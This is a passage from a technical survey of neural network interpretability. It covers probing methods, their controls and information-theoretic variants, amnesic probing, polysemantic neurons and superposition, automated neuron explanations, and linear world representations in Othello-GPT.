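They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers above its word embeddings, the numbers that stand for each word at the input. On the first layer, linear probes and probes with one hidden layer had almost the same accuracy but very different selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
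|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Of 1,000 words, the larger of the first two probes tags 973 correctly and the linear one 972. When the tags are arbitrary, the larger probe gets 928 right and the linear one only 712. The larger probe's one extra correct tag could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. The linear probe's score is better evidence about ELMo, because a probe that gets only 712 arbitrary tags right could hardly get 972 real ones right unless the activations were already organised by part of speech.

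However, the subtraction doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from the probe and how much from the network. The larger probe, with a selectivity of 4.5, may have relied on the same organisation in ELMo's representations as the linear one, so ELMo may have contributed more than 4.5 points. Barez and colleagues, who still present selectivity as a baseline for probes in 2026, interpret a low value as a sign that we can't tell whether the probe used the network's organisation or learned the task itself.

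Selectivity can also change a comparison with a random network. With the larger probe, ELMo's second layer scored 97.0% on parts of speech, and an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings scored 97.1%. But selectivity was 8.8 for the trained layer and only 1.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network rely on the identity of the word, which is harder to recover from ELMo's second layer, so that a probe there has to use something else. When a trained and a random network score the same, as with BERT and film reviews, their probes may therefore be reaching that score in different ways.

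Simple probes can miss things. When the task was to find the word on which another word grammatically depends, the simplest probe reached 89.0% and one with a hidden layer 92.3%, although the latter had a selectivity of −0.7. Hewitt and Liang accept that some information about sentence structure may be out of reach for the simplest probes, and that a researcher might then choose a larger one and tune it for selectivity. (The same difficulty came up later with Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game.)

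A control task also assumes that the activations cannot contain the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on a control task. This made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, but another experiment in the paper had suggested the opposite. The labels are random, but each one depends only on the word, so they can be learned from activations that identify the word. A high control score therefore partly reflects what the activations contain.

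The original design suits properties of single words, but *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences. One way to generalise the design is to identify a shortcut the probe might use and build a control that leaves only that shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

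### Measuring the effort

Zhang and Bowman had to cut the labels to 1% before the untrained encoder fell far behind, and Hewitt and Liang had to shrink their larger probe to make it more selective. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, regard both steps as indirect ways of measuring the effort a probe needs to reach its score, and they propose measuring that effort directly, in bits.

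Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the tags. She wants to send them to Bob in the shortest possible message. Without a probe, each of 45 tags costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. If Alice has a probe that gives the correct tag a probability p, that tag costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and only 0.07 bits at p = 0.95. Bob needs the probe to decode the message, so its cost counts too:

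description length = bits for the tags, given the probe + bits for the probe

The number is small only if a probe predicts the tags well and is itself cheap to describe.

Voita and Titov calculate the message length in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights along with the tags, using fewer bits for weights whose exact values matter little. Training minimises the total length, so it removes parts of the probe that take more bits to send than they save. In the online code, Alice sends only the tags. She sends the first 0.1% uncompressed, and she and Bob both train the same probe on them. She then uses the probe to encode the next 0.1%, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this with growing blocks until Bob has all the tags. The online message is short if the probe learns the task from few examples.

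For a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on ELMo, the variational code gave these lengths in kilobits (accuracies are from an ordinary probe):

| ELMo activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

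Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet sending the random tags took a message over 60% longer. On the first layer, the trained probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in its two hidden layers, while the one for random tags kept 272 and 260. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on the word embeddings with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags for all ten.

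They also compared ELMo with a copy whose layers above the embeddings had random weights. Accuracy on parts of speech was 97.8% for the trained first layer and 95.7% for the random one, a seemingly small difference. The online code took 192 kilobits for the trained layer, 294 for the random one and 462 for the word embeddings alone. Random mixing of neighbouring words thus shortens the code considerably, as Zhang and Bowman's results would suggest, and training shortens it further.

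The two codes do not always agree. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random second layer than for the trained one (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), but the online code was clearly longer for the random layer (65 against 55). Description length seems to be a more stable measure than accuracy, but Belinkov points out that it still depends on the kind of probe and the dataset.

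### The argument for the best possible probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that researchers should keep probes simple. In their view, probing is an attempt to estimate how much information the activations carry about a property. Information theory has a standard measure for this, called mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

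Here T is the tag and R the activations. H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, but the average number of bits per tag that Alice would need with a given probe is an upper limit on it.

For English parts of speech, the entropy of the tags, H(T), was 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so the activations carry at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tags. If a weaker probe left 0.50 bits, the estimate would drop to 3.11 even though BERT was the same. On this view, a weak probe can only underestimate the information, so researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether the activations encode linguistic structure or the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel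 and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can only learn the task from activations that carry the information.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that processing data cannot add information, so BERT's activations can't contain more about parts of speech than the sentence itself. If BERT never gives two different sentences the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so they also contain no less. A perfect probe would therefore get the same result from BERT as from the raw text, or from a random network that keeps sentences distinct. They accept that perfect probes would teach us about language and nothing about the network.

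Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, a simpler source of information that gives each word the same numbers in every sentence. In English, fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about parts of speech, and BERT left 0.16 bits less, a difference of 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText on this task in only five of eleven languages. Its measured advantage was slightly negative in the other six, but the true advantage cannot be negative, so the probes were missing information. BERT did better in all eleven languages on grammatical relations between words, but by 12% at most.

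Pimentel and colleagues also criticise the design of control tasks. Real words can be ambiguous ("love" is a noun or a verb), but in a control task every word has a single tag, so a lookup table is the best possible probe. They also object that selectivity penalises probes that memorise well, although memory is part of knowing a language. The larger probe on ELMo often tagged the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, and Hewitt and Liang suspected that it was combining separate cues for plurals and names, which would misrepresent what ELMo encodes. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe made fewer mistakes overall, so the simpler probe is more likely to mislead.

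Pimentel and colleagues recommend comparing the activations with a reduced version of themselves, such as one stripped of context, instead of using a control task. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows, in theory and in experiments, that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent as controls. The remaining disagreement is less about controls than about what to measure. Pimentel and colleagues want to measure all the information that any probe could extract. Hewitt and Liang want to know how much of a score is due to the activations rather than the probe. Voita and Titov measure how easily a probe can learn the property from the activations.

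Pimentel and colleagues are right about total information, but by their own theorem it would be the same for BERT and for many random networks, so it is a poor guide to what training has done. They suggest that future work should study how easy the information is to extract, but leave open how to define ease. Any definition has to include a limit on the probe's size or training data. Description length is one way to set such a limit, and requiring a linear probe is a cruder one. Ease of extraction also matters when building detectors from activations, and researchers later compared sparse autoencoders with plain probes by building such detectors.

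### Information that is present and information that is used

Probes can easily extract information that a network doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences with a past-tense main verb. Because the tense never varied, knowing it could not help with the task. Yet a probe on one of these networks could tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe on a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data reached 82.9%.

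Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. In a further experiment on ordinary data, the same kind of network's tense score fell from 82.5% to 61.4% when the network started from random embeddings instead. That is still above chance, so the activations contained some information about tense even without the pretrained embeddings.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information about a property from BERT's final activations to test whether BERT used it to predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

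BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before the removal:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words predicted after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
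| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes found phrase boundaries fairly easily, but removing the information about those boundaries did no harm. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no relation to the damage from removing the property.

In these runs, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, which is closer to how BERT was trained, removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%. The loss was concentrated in grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

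The harmless removals show only that BERT's last step does not depend on linearly available information about phrase boundaries. BERT may have used that information earlier. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers, BERT's predictions got somewhat worse. The procedure also leaves nonlinear information in place, and later layers sometimes recovered a property after its removal.

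A large drop in accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because the procedure may remove more than the intended property. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and the procedure removed 585 directions to eliminate the detailed parts of speech and 738 to eliminate the grammatical relations, which left little information of any kind. To check whether the right information had been removed, Elazar and colleagues supplied the true labels and retrained the final layer. Restoring the 12 parts of speech raised accuracy from 61.9% to 97.3%, which is higher than BERT's original score, so the extra labels and training must account for some of the recovery. Restoring the grammatical relations raised accuracy to only 73.8%, which suggests that the procedure had removed other information too.

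*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments, and only the one on the 12 parts of speech still passed the random control. In the other two, removing random directions hurt word prediction more than the targeted removal did. Accuracy was 4.9% after random removal and 14.6% after targeted removal for the detailed parts of speech, and 4.7% and 8.7% for grammatical relations.

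The removal method turned out to have caused the failure. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tried mean projection, a much simpler method that needs no trained probe. For each class, it subtracts the average activation of all other words from the average for words in that class, then removes the resulting direction. Removing the detailed part-of-speech tags this way took 45 directions instead of 765. A probe for the tags then scored 16.7%, not far above the 13.2% from always guessing the most common tag. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. Removing grammatical relations lowered it to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for the random control.

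So BERT does use this information, but depends on it much less than the original drops of more than 80 points suggested. LEACE, a more elaborate method that provably removes all linear information about a property, gave a similar result, with word prediction at 71.0% for the detailed parts of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with the averages and adding LEACE if the control results justify it.

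## 2020 to 2023: Unreadable neurons and the superposition hypothesis

A probe needs a concept chosen in advance. A simpler method is to look at the inputs that activate a single neuron and write down what they have in common. Between 2020 and 2023 researchers tried this on an image classifier and then on a whole language model, and it failed for most of the language model's neurons. Many of them concluded that networks store more features than they have neurons, so we can't expect a single neuron to have a single meaning. In 2026 critics including Nick Cammarata, who had co-written the first of these studies, contested that conclusion.

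### The cat-and-car neuron

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1. After thousands of hours examining its neurons, they believed that the typical neuron was understandable, and for some neurons they had several kinds of evidence. For example, neurons that seemed to detect curves responded to both photos and artificial drawings of curves. As the researchers rotated a photo, the neuron for one orientation gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next became active. They could also set the weights by hand to detect curves, and the result behaved much like the original.

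Other neurons were hard to explain this way. Neuron 4e:55 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that these share a visual detail, such as two round shiny things side by side, because the neuron's feature visualisations showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared feature. This is fairly good evidence against a common shape or texture, though it depends on people's judgement of strange-looking images. It doesn't show whether later layers treat cats and cars differently.

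Polysemantic neurons are a serious problem for explaining a network through its connections. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

Olah and colleagues also found a clue to how such neurons arise. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal goes to several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from other things, so an inability to tell cars from dogs can't explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still detect which one is present. This was one circuit in one network,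 and they presented their general claims as speculative.

### Scoring an explanation for every neuron

Researchers cannot spend thousands of hours studying every network by hand. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) instead used GPT-4 to interpret the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model with 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400).

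*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. The researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and took the 20 that activated a given neuron most. They gave GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activations, and it wrote a short explanation of the neuron, such as "days of the week". A second copy of GPT-4 then received only the explanation and some other text, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each word. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

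Suppose a neuron responds strongly to cats and less strongly to cars, and GPT-4 explains it as "cats":

| | My | cat | likes | your | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted from "cats" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.83, even though the explanation leaves out cars. The score would usually be lower with more text and more cars, but the example shows that 0.8 is not a very strict threshold.

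OpenAI reported that the explanations of over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. A later audit put the number of neurons scoring at least 0.8 at about 1,700, which is under 0.6% of the total. For 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity. Scores were lower in later layers, and they fell sharply when the researchers applied the method to larger models.

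Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They generated phrases that fit each explanation, and also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron. The neurons were active on only 64% of the phrases that fit their explanations, and only 50% of the phrases that activated them fit the explanations. The "days of the week" neuron responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

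As a control, Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons. The F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.56 for the real pairs and 0.00 for the random ones. The explanations therefore contain information about their neurons, but they are often wrong. Among these 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it did not help identify the better explanations.

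The original scoring makes such errors easy to miss. It used ten excerpts per neuron, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds only to "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", half of the explanation is wrong, but the score will reveal this only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains it, the chance is about 0.05%. EleutherAI, a research group, similarly complains that a broad explanation can achieve a high correlation even when it leads the simulator to mark the word "stop" in every context.

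Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect behaviour in the way their explanations imply. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is", so they took the activation of a "years" neuron from a prompt about one year and inserted it into a prompt about another. If the neuron encodes the year, the answer should change to match. They found little or no such effect. The test is demanding because if several neurons encode the year together, replacing one of them may leave the answer unchanged.

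### The toy model

By this time superposition had become a more precise hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built very small networks in which the researchers knew all the features, because they had made them up. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

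h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature in h. Multiplying by Wᵀ reads the directions back out, using the same kind of weighted sum as the cat score. The numbers in b shift each output up or down, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training reduces the total error

Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, that is, how costly a mistake about it is.

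Elhage and colleagues trained this network to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

We can calculate the interference in a pentagon. Take five directions of length 1, each 72 degrees from the next. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, then WᵀWx is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). ReLU removes the two negative numbers. With b = 0, the outputs are as follows:

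| Active features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the network can remove the remaining interference by making the directions longer and b negative. With a length of 1.20 and b = −0.45, the output is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), but weak features come out too weak. For example, an input of 0.5 gives about 0.28. The trained networks made similar adjustments.

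The third row shows a worse failure. Features 1 and 3 are active, but the strongest output is for feature 2, which is absent. Whether this matters depends on sparsity. Two or more features are active together in about 8% of inputs if each is active 10% of the time, but in 81% if each is active half the time, and then most reconstructions suffer.

ReLU is essential. Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without it as a comparison, and it never stored more features than it had dimensions. Its error behaves roughly like

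Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

with the second sum over all pairs of different features. The first part shrinks as the network stores more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. Without ReLU an overlap of −0.81 is as harmful as one of +0.81, and an extra feature never repays its cost. With ReLU, negative overlaps do no harm when only one feature is active.

A smaller case shows how importance and sparsity interact. Suppose there are two features but only one dimension, each feature is either 0 or 1, and each is active with probability p. The first has importance 1 and the second a lower or equal importance I. If the network gives the dimension to the first feature, the best it can do for the second is always to guess its average, p, at an expected cost of I·p(1 − p). Alternatively, it can store the features in opposite directions, as +1 and −1. Then it makes no mistake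 unless both are active, in which case they cancel out and it misses both, at an expected cost of p²(1 + I). Of these two arrangements, the second is better when

p < I / (1 + 2I)

Two equally important features should therefore share the dimension if each is active less than a third of the time. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, they should share only if each is active less than about 8% of the time. Elhage and colleagues did a similar calculation for features of varying strength and found that trained networks also switched abruptly from one arrangement to another.

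The units of h are not yet real neurons, because rotating all the directions together would leave the output unchanged. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied ReLU to h as well, so that such a rotation would generally change the output. With ten features and five neurons, every neuron represented a single feature when the features were active at least half the time, and every neuron was polysemantic when they were active 8% of the time or less. Between those levels, a single network had both kinds of neuron.

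In another toy network, which had to compute absolute values, many neurons responded to one main feature and more weakly to a few others. Such a neuron seems to have a single meaning if you look only at its strongest activations, because the other features appear only at lower ones. Anyone who interprets neurons from their top examples, as the OpenAI project did, can therefore miss part of what they respond to.

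The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition and therefore polysemantic neurons. It can't show that this happens in real networks, because the experimenters supplied the sparse features and chose to have more of them than the model had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. They point out that the model agrees with observations of real networks, such as readable and polysemantic neurons in the same layer, and more polysemantic neurons in the later layers of InceptionV1, where features are presumably rarer. Researchers already knew most of this when they built the model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

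### Other reasons why a neuron may be unreadable

If a network gives every feature a direction and has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several of them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) still uses this counting argument. Superposition therefore makes polysemantic neurons almost certain. But the odds formula also depends on how likely such neurons are without superposition, and they can arise in several other ways.

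**A rotated basis.** Suppose two neurons both have a resting value of 1. A cat raises both by 0.7, while a car raises the first by 0.7 and lowers the second by 0.7. The first neuron responds to both cats and cars, but there are only two features, and they don't interfere because their directions are at right angles. Adding the two activations gives a clean cat signal, and subtracting the second from the first gives a clean car signal. The ReLU in each neuron creates some pressure during training to align features with neurons, but this pressure may be weak when features are rare, because misalignment mostly does damage when several are active at once.

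A network may also need a mixture for its calculations. One way to multiply two numbers is

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

A neuron that computes the first square is active when either x or y is large. If x and y mean unrelated things, the neuron looks polysemantic, even though two neurons are enough to represent two quantities. One could also say that x + y is the real feature and the observer has the wrong list of concepts.

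The network may represent the property nonlinearly rather than as a direction. For example, no single direction represents whether two neurons agree. Elhage and colleagues expect nonlinear representations to be inefficient and therefore uncommon, but *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* cites recent work in which some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

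A neuron may be described poorly because it has one meaning that the observer does not recognise. For example, a neuron that tracks entropy would become more active both when a gas heats up and when two gases mix, and somebody who had never studied thermodynamics might call it polysemantic. OpenAI listed concepts that people don't understand or have no words for among the possible reasons for its low scores.

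The low scores were also partly due to poor explanations. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and scores improved when it looked for counterexamples and revised its first attempt. For vision models, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes each neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts. When a simulator predicted activations from these descriptions, they scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods, which did badly. They also revealed roles that do not show up in a neuron's highest activations. So some of the low scores in such projects reflect the method of description, though a neuron that needs several concepts to describe it may well be polysemantic.

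In another experiment, the OpenAI researchers started from random directions in layer 10 and adjusted them to make their explanations score higher. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.718 for these directions, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This suggests that neurons are often the wrong units, as superposition predicts. A rotated basis predicts the same thing, because its readable directions don't coincide with neurons either. The comparison is also uneven, since the researchers optimised the directions for the score but not the neurons.

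The audit by Huang and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. When they trained a linear probe on 16 neurons with explanations similar to the one being tested, the F1 score rose to 0.73. With 16 random neurons from a layer, it was 0.69, so the concepts were almost as easy to find in random groups. This result is consistent with superposition, with a rotated basis, or with a probe that learned the task from its training data.

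### Evidence from sparse probes

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked for superposition in real language models, using probes that read at most k neurons, where k can be as low as 1. One neuron should be enough to detect a feature that has its own neuron, but if the network spreads the feature over several, a probe that reads a few more should do better. Probes this small have little capacity to memorise the task. The researchers tested over 100 features, from parts of speech to programming languages, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

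Many neurons in the early layers responded to large collections of unrelated words and phrases. No single neuron responded only to "social security", but a few together could identify it. For example, suppose three neurons all respond to "social security", and each also responds to its own random 1% of other phrases. One neuron alone can't reliably identify the phrase, but any other phrase has only a one in a million chance of activating all three.

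This is better evidence for superposition than polysemantic neurons alone. There are far more possible phrases than neurons, so a network that represents many phrases has to use the same neurons for several of them. The weights also suggest superposition. In toy models, superposition occurs with large weights and negative values of the bias b, which filter out interference, and Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mostly in the first quarter of the layers. There is no particular reason to expect it from a rotated basis. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody has a complete list of the features that a language model represents.

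In the middle layers, by contrast, some neurons seemed to be dedicated to a single property of the context, such as whether the text is Python code. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but this did not hold for every feature. Some features gained a dedicated neuron as the model grew, some split into finer features, and many showed no clear pattern. These results don't support the idea that neurons are generally unreadable.

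Proving that a neuron has only one meaning is also difficult. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the comparison texts contain only names of other people, the probe may select a neuron for politics in general, and if they contain random words, it may select one for people. A neuron that responds to more than the concept the researcher had in mind may be polysemantic, or it may represent a single broader concept. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot yet make definite statements about single-meaning neurons.

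These explanations call for different remedies. If the basis is merely rotated, researchers need to find no more directions than there are neurons. If the description of a neuron is poor, the neuron may only need a better one. If the cause is superposition, researchers need to find more directions than there are neurons, which Elhage and colleagues expected to be a major engineering problem in a large language model. They also considered training networks without superposition, which was easy in the toy models but made them less accurate. Much of the field chose to look for the larger set of directions, mostly with sparse autoencoders, which researchers later compared with plain probes.

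## 2020 to 2026: Failed readouts and ablations that exposed structure

In several cases between 2020 and 2026, researchers traced the failure of a simple method to a wrong assumption about how a network stores or uses information. This happened with a language model trained on a board game, with attempts to read language models' predictions from their middle layers, and with ablations in which important components seemed to do almost nothing. An attempt to explain how a model recalls facts also failed, but the reason is still unclear.

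### Othello: black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must enclose a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change colour. One move can change discs several squares away, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some calculation.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares, such as A4, with no rules or board, and had to predict a legal next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any of the games that begin with one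 particular opening move, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games outside its training data.

They then trained probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white. These are the error rates across the eight layers:

| Probe | Trained network | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% to 23.1% | 26.7% to 28.9% |
| Nonlinear (one hidden layer) | 1.7% to 11.3% | 25.4% to 26.4% |

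Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. The linear probes easily beat that baseline, but they did only a little better on the trained network than on a random one. The nonlinear probes did far better on the trained network. They couldn't recover the board from the random network's activations, so much of the computation needed to recover it must have happened in the trained network.

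Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information. They adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. From the edited activations, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could produce that board. This was strong evidence that the model tracks the board, apparently in a nonlinear form.

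If that was right, it was a problem for anyone trying to explain networks in terms of directions. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* considered whether the network might instead store simpler features linearly, with the probe computing the colours from them. Chris Olah had apparently predicted this in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, who expected a truly nonlinear representation.

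Nanda found the simpler features through a single neuron in layer 5. It responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. In both cases, the disc on D1 belongs to the opponent and the disc on E2 to the player about to move. The model has to predict moves for both players, and the rules stay the same if you swap the colours, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful to it than "black" and "white".

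This explains why the linear probes failed. The colour of a disc is the exclusive-or of who owns it and whose turn it is, which means that changing either one changes the colour and changing both leaves it the same. Let turn be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is, and let owner be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A linear probe computes a score from these two numbers and answers "black" if the score is positive. The last two columns show one such probe:

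| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour | turn + owner − 1 | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black | 1 | Black (right) |
| Black | Yours | White | −1 | White (right) |
| White | Mine | White | −1 | White (right) |
| White | Yours | Black | −3 | White (wrong) |

No linear probe can get more than three of the four rows right. Suppose the score is a × turn + b × owner + c. The scores add up to 2c both for the two rows where the disc is black and for the two where it is white. Getting both black rows right requires c to be positive, while getting both white rows right requires it to be negative, so the probe must get at least one row wrong.

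When the cases are equally common, ordinary training doesn't reach even three out of four. Because it penalises confident mistakes, a linear probe does best by giving each colour a probability of 50% every time. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on half of the 47% of squares that hold a disc, or 23.5% of all squares. The actual error rates of 20.4% to 23.1% are not much better, so the linear probes had probably learned where the discs were but very little about their colours.

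If the explanation is correct, colour should become linear once the turn is held fixed. Nanda trained a linear probe only on moves by one player and it was almost perfect. It also worked reasonably well on the other player's moves if Nanda reversed its answers. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" on all moves. These are the lowest error rates in any layer (their figures for colour differ slightly from Li's, although they used the same network):

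| Probe | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 1.3% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 0.4% |

Their random-network control is less convincing. A linear probe on random activations reached at most 37% accuracy, while always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game reaches 61.8%. The control probe therefore failed to capture even the information available without a network. Li's random control, with error rates below 29%, better indicates what random activations contain.

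The evidence from steering doesn't depend on that control. In 1,000 test positions, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at every layer and compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. For changing a disc's colour, there were 2.72 errors per position without intervention, 0.12 with Li's gradient method and 0.10 with the added direction. For removing a disc, the figures were 2.73, 0.11 and 0.02. Adding a direction is also easier to interpret than gradient descent against a flexible probe, which might push the activations far from anything the model normally produces.

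The first linear probes failed because the model represented the information in a different form, which turned out to be simple. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a model. They imagine a neuron in a physics model whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. You could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law of gravitation uses. Whether a representation counts as linear can therefore depend on which property the researcher looks for.

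The linear board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this becomes more common towards the end. With few empty squares left, the model may be able to find legal moves by some shortcut. But it still uses the board late in the game, because changing the board directions then changes its predictions (0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the intervention).

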